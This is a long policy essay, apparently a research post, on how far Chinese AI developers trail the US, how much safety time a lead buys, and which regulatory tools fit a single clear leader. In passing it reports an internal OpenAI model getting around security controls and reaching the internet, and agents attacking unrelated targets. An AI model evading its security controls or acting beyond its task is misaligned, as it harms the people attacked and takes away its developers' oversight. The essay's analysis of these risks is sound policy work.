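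In July, Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which "all but erased" the American lead, according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next* (2026). The blogger scaling01 found in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026) that the size of the lead depends on the index. Kimi K3 was less than two months behind the US frontier on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, which weights coding and agents heavily, but about five months behind on a preliminary estimate of its Epoch score.

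The gap was also large in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models. When tested on 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, Kimi K3 never managed to run code of its choice on the target, while the best American models did so on about 20.

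Many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 index points, behind the best closed ones from January to May 2026. At 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months. The four-month figure is how long ago a closed model had the same score, while the seven-month figure estimates how long the follower still needs, which is how a lead was defined earlier. For the same reason, scaling01 puts Kimi K3 about five months behind but expects Chinese developers to need almost nine months to match Claude Mythos Preview.

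The gap for open models is again larger on private tests than on public ones, probably because developers can train for tests they can see. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, finds a gap of 8 to 10 months on private tests and 4 to 6 on public ones. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* puts GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, 4 to 7 months behind in hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open-weight models. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.2's successor 6 to 7 months behind.

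| Source | Model or models | Basis | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese models, 2023 to 2025 | Epoch Capabilities Index | 7 on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Nine benchmarks, some private | About 8 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Epoch index, preliminary | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight models, early 2026 | Epoch index | 4 on average |
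| UK AISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | Hacking tests | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3, October 2026 | Hacking tests | 6 to 7 |

Some reports describe a much smaller gap. According to Business Today (2026), Stanford's AI Index calls it "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. But Rogelberg (2026) notes that the 2.7% compares ratings based on users' votes. The zero point of such ratings is arbitrary, so a percentage difference means little. More recently, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, put the gap at up to nine months. Six months is a reasonable estimate to use in calculations, though the true gap could easily be four or eight months.

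### How much time a lead can buy

Suppose two developers have been moving at the same speed, with the leader *L* months ahead. The leader slows to a fraction *r* of that speed, and the follower does not slow. Each month, the follower makes one month of progress and the leader makes *r* months, so the lead shrinks by 1 − *r* months. The lead therefore lasts *L*/(1 − *r*) months.

With a lead of six months and half speed, the follower draws level after 6/0.5 = 12 months. In that year the leader makes six months' worth of progress, which would have taken six months at full speed, so it has gained six extra months. The same calculation for other speeds gives:

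| Leader's speed | Months until the follower draws level | Leader's progress, in months at full speed | Extra months gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full stop | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Half | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| Three quarters | 24 | 18 | 6 |

The extra time always equals the original lead, because the leader makes *r* × *L*/(1 − *r*) months' worth of progress in *L*/(1 − *r*) months, a difference of *L*. The leader's speed only determines when it gets that time. A full stop gives researchers six extra months with today's models, while half speed spreads them over a year, during which the models improve by about 7 index points. If later models are both more dangerous and more useful for safety research, it makes sense to save most of the lead for them.

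A government that wants to stay two months ahead can use only four months of a six-month lead. It could also misjudge the lead. Suppose it believes the lead is eight months and slows its developers to half speed, expecting the follower to catch up in 16 months. If the lead is really four months, the follower will catch up in eight. The follower might also speed up by using AI in its own research. At one and a half times its present speed, it would close a six-month gap with a half-speed leader in six months instead of 12.

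### When the follower depends on the leader

The arithmetic so far assumes that Chinese developers would progress just as fast without American help. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) ask how large the gap would be if the United States slowed down. They separate what China produces with its own chips, researchers and data from what it gets from America through distillation, smuggled chips, espionage, purchased training tasks and the use of American models in research.

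In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This is much cheaper than discovering the same abilities by trial and error. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) estimates that about 4 billion tokens are enough to distil DeepSeek's R1 model, and that MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude. Its guess is that distillation lets a company match broad capabilities with several times less compute.

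Distillation probably does not fully make up for the difference in compute. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) together. Distillation also works less well for much smaller models. R1 scored 79.8% on a mathematics competition, while its distilled copies scored 72.6% with 32 billion parameters and 28.9% with 1.5 billion. A model usually still needs its own reinforcement learning to reason well across many kinds of task.

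Developers also copy methods. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, helped by published research, by staff who changed jobs and by knowing that the idea worked. Copying goes both ways, since American companies can read Chinese papers and study Chinese open-weight models. But followers have more to learn from the leader than the reverse. Once a follower catches up, it has to find the next improvement itself, so catching up would probably be easier than overtaking.

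Theft could close the gap entirely, because a spy who copies a model's parameters gets the complete model, including any abilities that distillation would have missed.

The AI Futures Project estimates a raw American lead of four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American development halted. This implies that China would keep between a third and two thirds of its present speed. Suppose it would keep half, and the other half is proportional to the leader's speed. If the leader slows to half speed, the follower slows to three quarters. A six-month lead then lasts 24 months, instead of the 12 it would last if the follower kept its full speed, and the leader gains 12 extra months instead of six.

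This estimate is a judgement by a group that favours pacing, and small changes to it matter a lot. If China kept 80% of its speed, it would close a six-month lead after only 7.5 months of a halt. China would also not slow down immediately, because its developers could go on distilling existing American models and catching up on published methods for some time. However, it would be wrong to assume that China's progress is completely independent of American work, since that ignores the distillation that American companies complain about.

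### What better security adds

The AI Futures Project argues that better security would let American companies slow down and still stay ahead, because Chinese developers would get less American help and find it harder to steal American models. Suppose an American company at full speed would build a dangerous model in 12 months, and a Chinese rival would need 18 months on its own. If spies steal the American model within a month of its completion, the lead is at most one month. If the company instead spends three extra months preventing the theft, it finishes after 15 months and is three months ahead. The AI Futures Project considers American companies far from secure against a determined government.

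Protecting parameters does not stop distillation, because a distiller needs only the model's answers. Companies can check customers' identities, look for accounts that collect answers in bulk, or limit their best models to vetted users. These measures reduce revenue and inconvenience honest customers. They matter more under rules such as the nine-month rule, which could let a foreign company with access use a new American model for AI research before its developer could.

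### Whether safeguards have to give way

Some politicians and companies argue that the United States should loosen safety rules to stay ahead. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri (2025) calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice" and quotes OpenAI's warning of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The most persuasive version of the argument is that accepting some danger now could let the country gain a lasting lead and set the rules later from a position of strength.

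Abiri replies that dropping safeguards to stay ahead works only if the lead lasts, if rules slow companies down, and if being ahead improves security more than safeguards do. He disputes all three. The measured gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9% to 2% in 13 months, so any lead a country gains by dropping safeguards may soon disappear. He cites evidence that clear rules can attract investment, including a 15% increase in funding for financial companies in "regulatory sandboxes". And models without safeguards could help people make biological weapons, or escape their developers' control, whichever country built them.

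The last point is the strongest. An American model that escapes control in an American data centre is dangerous to Americans even if China is two years behind. The point about short leads helps supporters of pacing less, because a lead that disappears quickly at full speed disappears even faster during a slowdown. The evidence on investment hardly applies to pacing, because a regulatory sandbox lets companies try products under supervision, often with some rules relaxed, while a limit on pace is meant to slow them down.

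The two views conflict less when a safeguard causes little delay. Incident reports, embedded evaluators and a few weeks of extra testing would take up only a small part of a six-month lead, even if the other side is right about China. A slowdown of a year or more would use up the whole lead, unless China depends heavily on American work or slows down as well.

Foreign open-weight models are a problem whatever pace the United States sets, because nobody can recall them once they are released. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the government tests. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn published Firefox security fixes into working attacks, for about $1,000 each, before users had received the update. The White House's voluntary review so far does not cover open-weight models, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on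 capability. On safety, it didn’t*. If a slowdown used up the American lead, defenders would also lose their current head start over attackers.

### Export controls and bargaining

Export controls restrict China's access to advanced chips and the machines that make them. In the arithmetic above, they lower the speed China could maintain on its own. If the controls cut it from 50% to 40% of the present speed, a six-month lead would provide 15 extra months instead of 12.

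According to Epoch AI's newsletter, the gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, partly because of these controls. Chinese companies can still smuggle chips or rent them through cloud services, and China may eventually learn to make better ones itself. In ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition*, Chhabra, a former White House technology official, argues that China's successes do not show that controls have failed. He says the right comparison is with where China would be if it had the chips as well as the talent and the energy.

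Restricting China's access to chips is in tension with asking for its cooperation. Anthropic, which competes with the companies that the controls hold back, argues that tighter controls and action against distillation would make successful safety talks more likely because China would be negotiating from behind. But China may see such talks as an attempt to make its disadvantage permanent. In the model by Stafford and colleagues, a bitter rival that is only somewhat behind gambles on an unsafe version of the technology, so controls that leave China a few months behind could increase the danger.

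If China receives chips in exchange for restraint and the agreement collapses after a year, it keeps the chips. A compromise would be to allow sales only to data centres that accept inspection, and to increase sales gradually while both sides comply.

The form of the limit also affects whether China can catch up. If both countries could improve their models by the same number of points a year, the American lead would stay the same. A ceiling on capability would let China reach the level at which the Americans stopped. American negotiators would presumably prefer the annual limit and Chinese negotiators the ceiling.

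### What an agreement would have to verify

The AI Futures Project thinks domestic pacing can gain at most a year or so if China does not slow down, whereas an international agreement could gain years and perhaps decades. But an agreement needs much stronger verification than domestic pacing does. An American company that cheats risks prosecution and has employees who might report it, while a government can hide a data centre, punish whistleblowers and tamper with equipment.

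Hidden chips matter most when the limit is strict. Suppose each country has five million AI chips and may use 5% of them, or 250,000, for capability research. A country that hides another 250,000 doubles the chips it can use for that research and still passes every inspection of its declared data centres. Inspectors would therefore have to trace chips from the factory onwards, which is harder for smuggled chips and for those that China makes itself.

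They would also have to check what the declared chips are doing. They could install devices on the network cables inside data centres, because training a large model usually requires far more traffic between machines than answering customers' questions. They could also rebuild data centres to run finished models but not train new ones. Neither method is ready for use between hostile governments. The AI Futures Project writes that, without preparation, each country might have to switch off most of its AI chips for a while. A long agreement would also leave both countries with many chips that they could use for research if the agreement broke down.

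### What the two governments have agreed

Presidents Trump and Xi met in Washington on 25 September 2026. According to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), they set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications.

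The Trump-Xi summit produced no binding agreement on AI. Mills (2026) reports in *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* that Xi called for AI to remain "under human control", while Trump said he would not change American regulation of advanced AI. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there were "no specific new AI developments".

An incident channel could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, though it would not slow anyone down. If a swarm of American agents attacked Chinese computers by accident, as OpenAI's agents attacked unrelated targets in 2026, American officials could quickly explain that nobody had ordered the attack. Regular contact could also help specialists from both countries start testing ways to count chips and monitor data centres. That work would have to begin well before a slowdown. If both began on the same day, negotiators would have only about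 a year to finish an agreement before the American lead ran out, even by the AI Futures Project's estimate.

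## What a clear leader would do with its lead

An American lead over China is useful only if the leading companies are willing to use the time it gives them. Close rivals at home make that difficult. This would change if one company got more than six months ahead of the other American developers, as OpenAI did with GPT-4 in 2023.

A clear leader has more room for caution. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the safety level a leader can maintain rises in proportion to its lead. A clear leader also loses relatively less by waiting. The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted by Willison (2026), points out that developers recover much of a frontier model's cost in the few months before competitors catch up. A one-month delay uses up a third of that period if the nearest rival is three months behind, but only a twelfth if the rival is a year behind.

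But the leader has to know that it is ahead. Suppose it thinks its rival is equally likely to be nine months behind or, because of an unreleased model, only one. Although the average lead is five months, a four-month delay would still give the leader a 50% chance of losing first place. The leader also has to expect its lead to last. According to an opinion piece in Fortune (January 2025), new technical leads last months or even weeks. A company that expects rivals to catch up within weeks whatever it does may prefer to earn what it can before they do.

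The leader must also value safety more than a longer lead. Investors may well prefer the longer lead: Anthropic went public in November, and Karpf notes that it had boasted of a potential market of $30 trillion. Even concern about safety can be a reason to stay in front. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) imagines a company that sees an 80% chance of things going well if it develops AI quickly, but only 60% if a rival does. Stopping alone would then lower the chance of a good outcome. With a clear lead, the company could instead slow down and still finish first. If doing so raised the chance to 90%, slowing down would be worthwhile as long as the risk of losing first place was below one in three.

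### Three ways it could go

Suppose company A would finish a dangerous new model in 12 months and company B in 20, so A leads by eight months. With ordinary precautions, each model carries a 20% risk of catastrophe. The numbers here and below are invented.

A could spend six months of its lead on safety and still finish two months before B. If each month of extra work removed a tenth of the remaining risk, the risk from A's model would fall from 20% to about 11%. But B's model would still carry a 20% risk, so the chance of at least one catastrophe would fall only from 36% to 28.5%. If A published its methods and B adopted them without losing time, that chance would be about 20%. Much of the benefit of a leader's caution therefore depends on whether its followers adopt the same safety methods.

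Alternatively, A could use its best models to do research and widen the lead. If it moved one and a half times as fast as B for a year, it would make 18 months of progress while B made 12, and its lead would grow to 14 months. Executives could defend this as saving time for later, when models are more dangerous. But suppose A's safety work continues at the ordinary speed, so that after a year it is six months behind the models. If A then stops for six months to let the safety work catch up, the lead shrinks back to eight months. A would have had the same lead if it had kept to B's speed, without spending a year using models that its safety work did not yet cover. The plan makes sense only if better models speed up safety work too, and if A actually stops.

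It is uncertain how much AI-led research would widen a lead. IFP, a think tank, found evidence of rapid progress towards fully automated AI research, but found that it is less well understood how much this will accelerate capabilities. To widen its lead, A also has to speed up more than B does. If both doubled their speed, an eight-month lead would shrink to four months, because B would cover the same distance in half the time.

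B might also take more risk to catch up. Suppose it can skip four months of testing and safeguards and finish in month 16, which doubles its risk of causing a catastrophe to 40%. Leaving out the risk from A's model, the first company to finish gets 80 and the other gets 20, but B gets nothing if its model causes a catastrophe. If A finishes in month 12, B comes second either way, and rushing lowers its expected payoff from 16 to 12. If A waits until month 18, rushing puts B first and raises its expected payoff from 16 to 48. A can therefore use a little under four months of its lead for extra safety work before B has a reason to rush. Six months would be too long, unless B could not see that A had slowed down or A could assure B a share of the prize.

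### Telling the cases apart

| What an inspector could check | Leader spends its lead on safety | Leader widens its lead | Followers take more risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the best internal models | Shrinks | Grows | Shrinks |
| Leader's compute for capability research | Falls | Stays high or rises | May not change |
| Leader's wait before using a new model for research | Gets longer | Short or none | May not change |
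| Followers' testing and safeguards | Same or better | May not change | Reduced |

A shrinking gap could mean that the leader has become more careful or that its followers have become less careful, and the gap alone doesn't show which. A leader can also become more careful in some ways while speeding up in others, for example by adding safety staff while automating its research.

Anthropic, which leads on the broad indexes, though not clearly, shows signs of doing both. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company is moving more than 100 technical staff from reinforcement learning, pretraining and inference to projects such as alignment. Those teams advance the frontier, so the move sacrifices some progress on capabilities. But *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) relays a list by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin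 that includes $500 billion in computing deals, a team designing Anthropic's own chips, and heavy internal spending on accelerating AI research. Amodei replied that these were ordinary business and predated his call for pacing. That may be true, but the chips would still let Anthropic widen its lead later. How Anthropic divides the chips between research and other uses will be better evidence of what it is doing with its lead than how many it buys.

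### What past leaders did

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote unusually fluent text, but released only a small version because it feared misuse. It published larger versions in May and August. Its technical lead lasted about six months. In August, Nvidia announced a language model more than five times as large, and two recent graduates of Brown University released their own copy of the full GPT-2. OpenAI released the full model in November and reported that it had found no strong evidence of misuse.

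The staged release gave outsiders time to study GPT-2, but OpenAI kept developing its successor, GPT-3, which followed in 2020 with more than 100 times as many parameters. *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford* points out that the OpenAI policy director who explained the GPT-2 decision later co-wrote Anthropic's 2026 argument for being able to slow down. Unlike OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-2 in 2019, the proposed slowdown depended on rivals verifiably slowing down too.

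GPT-4 gave OpenAI a much longer lead, of about a year. OpenAI finished training it in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after months of safety testing. It withheld the model's size and training methods, citing both competition and safety. Altman said in April 2023 that the company was not yet training GPT-5. In July, OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured so far to a new team working on how to control superintelligent AI. It dissolved the team less than a year later, and former staff told reporters that the team had never received that share.

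The one clear leader of recent years delayed a release but did not keep its largest promise to spend resources on safety. It also put pressure on its rivals. After ChatGPT's success in late 2022, the New York Times reported that Google planned to "recalibrate" the risk it would accept when releasing AI products. This fits the idea that followers take more risk, although Google was reacting to a popular product and a threat to its search business as well as a technical lead.

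In April 2026, Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview to a small group of trusted defenders because of its hacking ability. OpenAI restricted a model with similar abilities the same month, so any lead in hacking was short. On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version with stronger safeguards. According to The Next Web, it topped every major benchmark and "briefly" made Anthropic the clear leader among public models. That lead never met the six-month standard for a clear lead, and by September OpenAI was less than a month behind.

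Companies also hold back for reasons other than being ahead. In August, OpenAI added safety practices after finding potentially critical hacking risks in its upcoming Astra model, while Anthropic argued that it needed no pause if it followed its own safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). In September, Lotz reports, OpenAI delayed training its most powerful models after an internal model got around security controls and reached the internet. The two companies were almost level at the time. Each company's findings about its own models seem to explain its restraint better than its ranking does.

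### Why a lead is hard to see

Public rankings leave out unreleased models. Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. In its August risk report, Anthropic referred to one model only as "Model 2". If two equally capable companies each improved by 14 index points a year, but one released nothing for six months, the other would look like a clear leader, seven points ahead in public scores, even though the two were still level.

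The companies can misjudge the gap too, because each compares its own internal models with its rivals' public ones. If two equally advanced companies each hold new models back for two months before release, each will seem to itself to be two months ahead. A careful company would allow for this, but it would have to guess how much its rival was holding back.

Changes in computing capacity can quickly alter a lead. A company that uses 30% of its chips for capability research could double that share by turning customers away, and a trailing company might be about to open a large data centre. Outsiders have to judge a lead from indirect signs. In a discussion of *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities*, one commenter doubts that xAI can be very close to the frontier, because it sells much of its compute to Anthropic. This is reasonable evidence, but a company might also sell spare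 chips because it needs cash or has lost the researchers to use them.

Benchmarks that are too easy hide differences between the best models. Under Epoch AI's formula, a model rated 181 would be clearly ahead of one rated 174, but its expected score would be less than four percentage points higher on WeirdML and only 0.2 points higher on ARC-AGI. A few badly written questions could cause differences that small.

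Checking whether a leader has slowed down is just as hard. Another commenter on StanislavKrym's post asks whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to reinforcement learning, as it would have done anyway. A reply suggests that staff would expose a fake pause. They might, but only if something were clearly false, and a real delay can require little sacrifice if it happens to suit the company's schedule.

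### Promises that depend on who is ahead

The most specific promise by a possible leader is in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, which took effect on 8 July. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or will imminently have, a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon develop one. In that case, Anthropic promises to delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

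A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI has plausibly doubled the pace of progress, which may happen soon if it has not already. The condition about competitors is harder to meet. If Anthropic thought there was a 70% chance that every rival was more than six months behind, it would probably be a clear leader, but a 70% chance is hardly "clear evidence", so it would not have to delay. Anthropic could also end a delay once it no longer believed that its lead was significant. Uncertainty about rivals' hidden models therefore makes a delay harder to start and easier to end.

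Anthropic makes all of these judgements itself. The policy does not define "soon" or "significant" in months. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, decide whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it if the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals already impose similar risks. In some cases outsiders must review the risk report, but the topics listed for their review do not include whether Anthropic is ahead.

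California's SB 53 requires companies to follow their published frameworks, but it probably does not make this promise enforceable, because Anthropic handles its legal duties in separate compliance documents. Anthropic also promises to match its competitors' precautions, delaying if necessary, when there is strong evidence that every developer with highly capable models can show it has contained the risk. Neither promise covers a close race against a careless rival. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, which leaves the decision open.

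The first version of the policy was stricter. It committed Anthropic to pause if the company could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive justified dropping that pledge by saying that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* concludes that only statements of intent remain. That goes slightly too far, because "we will delay" is still a promise that employees could accuse the company of breaking. But outsiders cannot hold Anthropic to it without knowing how far behind its rivals are.

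In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI committed to "stop competing with and start assisting" a value-aligned, safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before OpenAI did. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI's later *Planning for AGI and beyond* cited the clause as one way the company's structure discouraged racing. If a follower did stop competing, the leader could use its whole lead for safety work without worrying about that rival.

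OpenAI's Charter promises to stop competing with a rival that is close to building AGI first, but OpenAI decides whether the rival is close enough and whether its values and safety practices are good enough. Suppose OpenAI gave a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself 65%. OpenAI could keep competing by arguing that the rival was not going to get there first. If it gave itself only 10%, it could no longer argue this, but it could still judge the rival's safety practices inadequate. Euronews (2026) reports that OpenAI's new principles of April 2026 no longer include the promise. The Charter was still on OpenAI's website in June. Altman now prefers to share the technology so widely that nobody controls it alone.

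Amodei's remark that the race to the top works better from the front gives a reason to lead but doesn't commit Anthropic to using a lead in any particular way. In October he wrote that responsible practices are "hugely more effective" at influencing others if the company using them is at the frontier. Mowshowitz objects that by leading, Anthropic also pushes others to race towards superintelligence, and that it could still spread good practices from second or joint first place. Amodei accepts that the race to the top still works from behind, though less powerfully.

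Amodei's argument is a much better reason to stay at the frontier than to get further ahead. A company with a six-month lead could spend five months on safety and still be ahead when it talked to recruits, customers and governments. It would need another reason to keep all six months, such as distrust of its rivals or the lead's value to shareholders. Amodei does not say how large a lead the race to the top requires, so Anthropic's executives can decide that for themselves.

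## How the policy options change when one developer leads

A company that decides for itself how large a lead it needs may well keep its entire lead. A regulator could decide instead, but most proposed rules assume several companies of roughly equal strength. Some of these rules work quite differently when one company is more than six months ahead.

| Tool | Close rivals | One clear leader |
|---|---|---|
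| Ceiling on capability | Stops all of them within weeks of each other | Stops only the leader at first, and the others catch up |
| Same compute share for capability research | Slows everyone and keeps the order | Keeps the order and makes the lead last longer |
| Wait before new models do AI research | Reduces the reward for finishing first | Costs the leader most |
| Approval before release | Delays products and discourages careless work | Does little if the leader gains mainly from internal use |
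| Embedded evaluators | Can compare similar companies | Have one main target and nothing to compare it with |
| Agreements between companies | Would help most, but carry antitrust risk | Matter less, because the leader can slow down alone |

Suppose developer A's best model scores 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, developer B's scores 167, and both gain 14 points a year. If a law forbids any model above 176, A has to stop in less than two months, while B can continue for almost eight. The two are then level and will start from the same place when the regulator raises the limit, so the law has turned a clear lead into a close race.

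Pachocki's "common limits" would work a little differently, because a company could cross each one as soon as it reached the required safety milestone. A would have six months alone at the limit and could keep its lead by reaching the milestone before B arrived. That is a good incentive to do safety research, but it would also encourage A to declare the milestone reached too early.

Limiting both companies to the same share of compute for capability research doesn't change the gap in points, but it lengthens the time B needs to cover that gap. If both cut capability research from 66% of their compute to 20%, as in Dean and Larsen's example, they would progress at about 55% of their former speed under the earlier square-root model. B would then need 11 months instead of six to gain seven points, so a rule that suits close rivals would protect a clear leader from competition for almost twice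 as long.

A waiting period slows the leader's research most because nobody else has a model as useful for research. Unless the rule also covers the use of other developers' models, a rival could even use the leader's new model for research before the leader could. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's 14-day wait could grow over time. A developer with a clear lead could wait much longer and still stay ahead.

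The leader can more easily accept a requirement for approval before release, since few customers will leave during a 45-day review if no rival sells an equal model. But the leader also has the most to gain from keeping its best model for internal research, and Anthropic itself writes that the world cannot see what happens inside AI laboratories. Approval therefore has to cover internal use as well as release to have much effect.

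Inspectors could assign most of their staff to A, but no other company would have equally capable agents for comparison. If A's monitors caught only 60 of 100 planted violations, inspectors could not use a rival's results to judge whether 90 was possible. They would have to compare A with its own earlier models. They would also have less bargaining power, because losing access to A would mean losing most of what was worth inspecting. A legal right of access therefore matters more than it does when developers compete closely.

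### Duties that grow with the lead

A law could impose extra duties on a company once its best internal model was far enough ahead of the second-best developer's. The company might have to wait longer before using new models for research, use less compute on capabilities, or get approval for internal use. These duties would fall on the one company that can slow down without losing its lead, and whose models have failures nobody has seen before.

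The main objection to such duties is that a company expecting the government to slow it down once it gets ahead has less reason to invest and more reason to make its models look weak. It could also stay below the trigger by helping its nearest rival, which might be good for safety if it shared safety methods but bad if it shared better training techniques.

The trigger would also be hard to measure. If each company's score is uncertain by three points either way and the errors are independent, the gap between two companies is uncertain by about 4.2 points either way. A measured gap of seven points could then be a true gap of anywhere from about three to 11. The regulator would need to test every follower's internal models as well, because their public models might be months old.

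The law would have to define the lead in either points or months. If every company doubled its speed, a seven-point gap would last three months instead of six, but the leader's model would be just as far ahead. Points are the better trigger for duties meant to control a dangerous advantage because they measure how much more the leader can do, whereas months measure how soon a rival could take the lead.

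Karpf's question about who should pace the frontier is especially relevant here, because a leader that helped write the trigger could set it just above its own lead.

### Sharing safety methods and access

Much of the benefit of a leader's caution depends on what its followers do, so a law could require the leader to publish its safety methods. American antitrust enforcers obtained something similar in 1956, when AT&T settled a case by agreeing to license its existing patents, including those on the transistor, to almost anyone for free.

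The AI Futures Project's minimum for published safety research could serve this purpose. Companies could also meet that minimum by donating the compute to outside safety nonprofits. If publication gave B one extra month of progress, A would lose a third of a three-month lead but only a twelfth of a twelve-month lead, so it makes sense to require more sharing from a company that is further ahead.

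However, a company that has to share its discoveries may choose the safety projects that help its rivals least, even if those projects also help the public least. Requiring the company to use a share of its compute for safety research ensures that it does some, but evaluators would still have to judge whether the research was any good.

The government could also demand access to the leader's unreleased models, to test them and to use them for defence. If a model can find flaws in hospital software, officials could have those flaws fixed before anyone else has a comparable model. The danger is that the government would then have abilities that nobody outside it could match or check.

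Rivals could be allowed to inspect the leader. The AI Futures Project lists representatives of other companies among the possible auditors. They would know where to look and have a strong incentive to find faults, but they would also have incentives to exaggerate those faults and copy what they saw. AI auditors could reduce the copying, because an inspector can shut an AI down and wipe its memory after it reports, but the companies would still have to agree on whose AI to trust.

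Regulation could also give rivals the right to use the leader's best model on the same terms as other customers. This would stop the leader from keeping its most useful research tool to itself. However, rivals could distil the model, and a model too dangerous for the public may also be too dangerous for thousands of employees at another company. The least risky version would let vetted staff at rival companies use the model through the leader's servers, log their use, and give them no access to the parameters.

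### Monopoly law

Section 2 of the Sherman Act forbids a company to gain or keep a monopoly by excluding rivals. Without new legislation, courts could use it against a leader that bought chips mainly to keep them from competitors, or that pressed cloud companies not to serve those competitors. But the law allows a company to win by having a better product, and it does not require a monopolist to develop AI carefully or slowly.

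Market share is also a poor guide to who has the strongest model. Frazier (2026), in *The AI Frontier Must be Fiercely Competitive*, put OpenAI's share of consumer AI services at about 60% in January, yet Anthropic had the top-scoring model by September. Courts have usually required a share above 60% before calling a company a monopolist. A leader that kept its best model for internal research would have no market share from that model, although it might be the most powerful company in the industry.

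Monopoly cases are also slow. The Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020. A judge ruled against the company in August 2024 and, in September 2025, ordered it to share some of its search data with competitors. At 14 points a year, the best AI models would improve by almost 70 points in the nearly five years between the lawsuit and the order.

If a court broke up a leading developer, it could leave two or three companies with copies of the same model and staff trained in the same methods. Those companies would be in about as close a race as possible. Monopoly law can help stop a leader from blocking its rivals, but it is a poor way to control the pace of development.

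### Public control and a single national project

The government could instead take over the leader, or merge the leading developers into one national project. Such a project would have no domestic rival, and elected officials rather than shareholders would decide how to use its lead. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not control. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), Ackerman adds that nationalization must not rescue the investors and proposes to "give them $20 and bus fare". The Fifth Amendment requires just compensation when the government takes property, so the actual cost would probably be enormous.

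A national project would not necessarily be slower. Suppose three companies with a million chips each merge, and the government limits capability research to 20% of their combined compute. The project could use 600,000 chips for that research, nearly as many as the 660,000 that one unrestricted company uses in Dean and Larsen's example. To slow the research substantially, the government would have to set a much lower limit, and a president who wanted to beat China might raise it instead.

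The government would also be inspecting itself. The Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress created in 1946, both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety. Critics argued that promoting the industry undermined the commission's safety regulation, and Congress split the agency in 1974. Putting the work in one place would not guarantee secrecy, since Soviet spies got important designs out of the Manhattan Project.

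Adam Thierer argues in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that every major technological revolution eventually brings calls for central management or government ownership, always in the name of goals such as safety, security and jobs. That pattern should make people suspicious of such calls, but it does not show that they are always wrong. Governments did take control of nuclear weapons, and few people think that private companies should have kept them. The harder, political problem for Ackerman is that nationalisation would give the security state direct control of the models, when Ackerman already objects to the AI industry embedding itself in that state.

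Some versions are less centralised. Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, considers an American-led partnership of allied governments and companies, along with ways to use control over computing to prevent secret frontier training. Several governments would have a say, although the United States would still have the most. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) instead proposes that a partnership of "bridge powers" build its own frontier models. By the paper's estimate, the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI compute, so all other countries together have a third as much. The partnership could make its members less dependent on an American leader, but if it succeeded, it would also add a competitor to the race.

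### What sole access would allow

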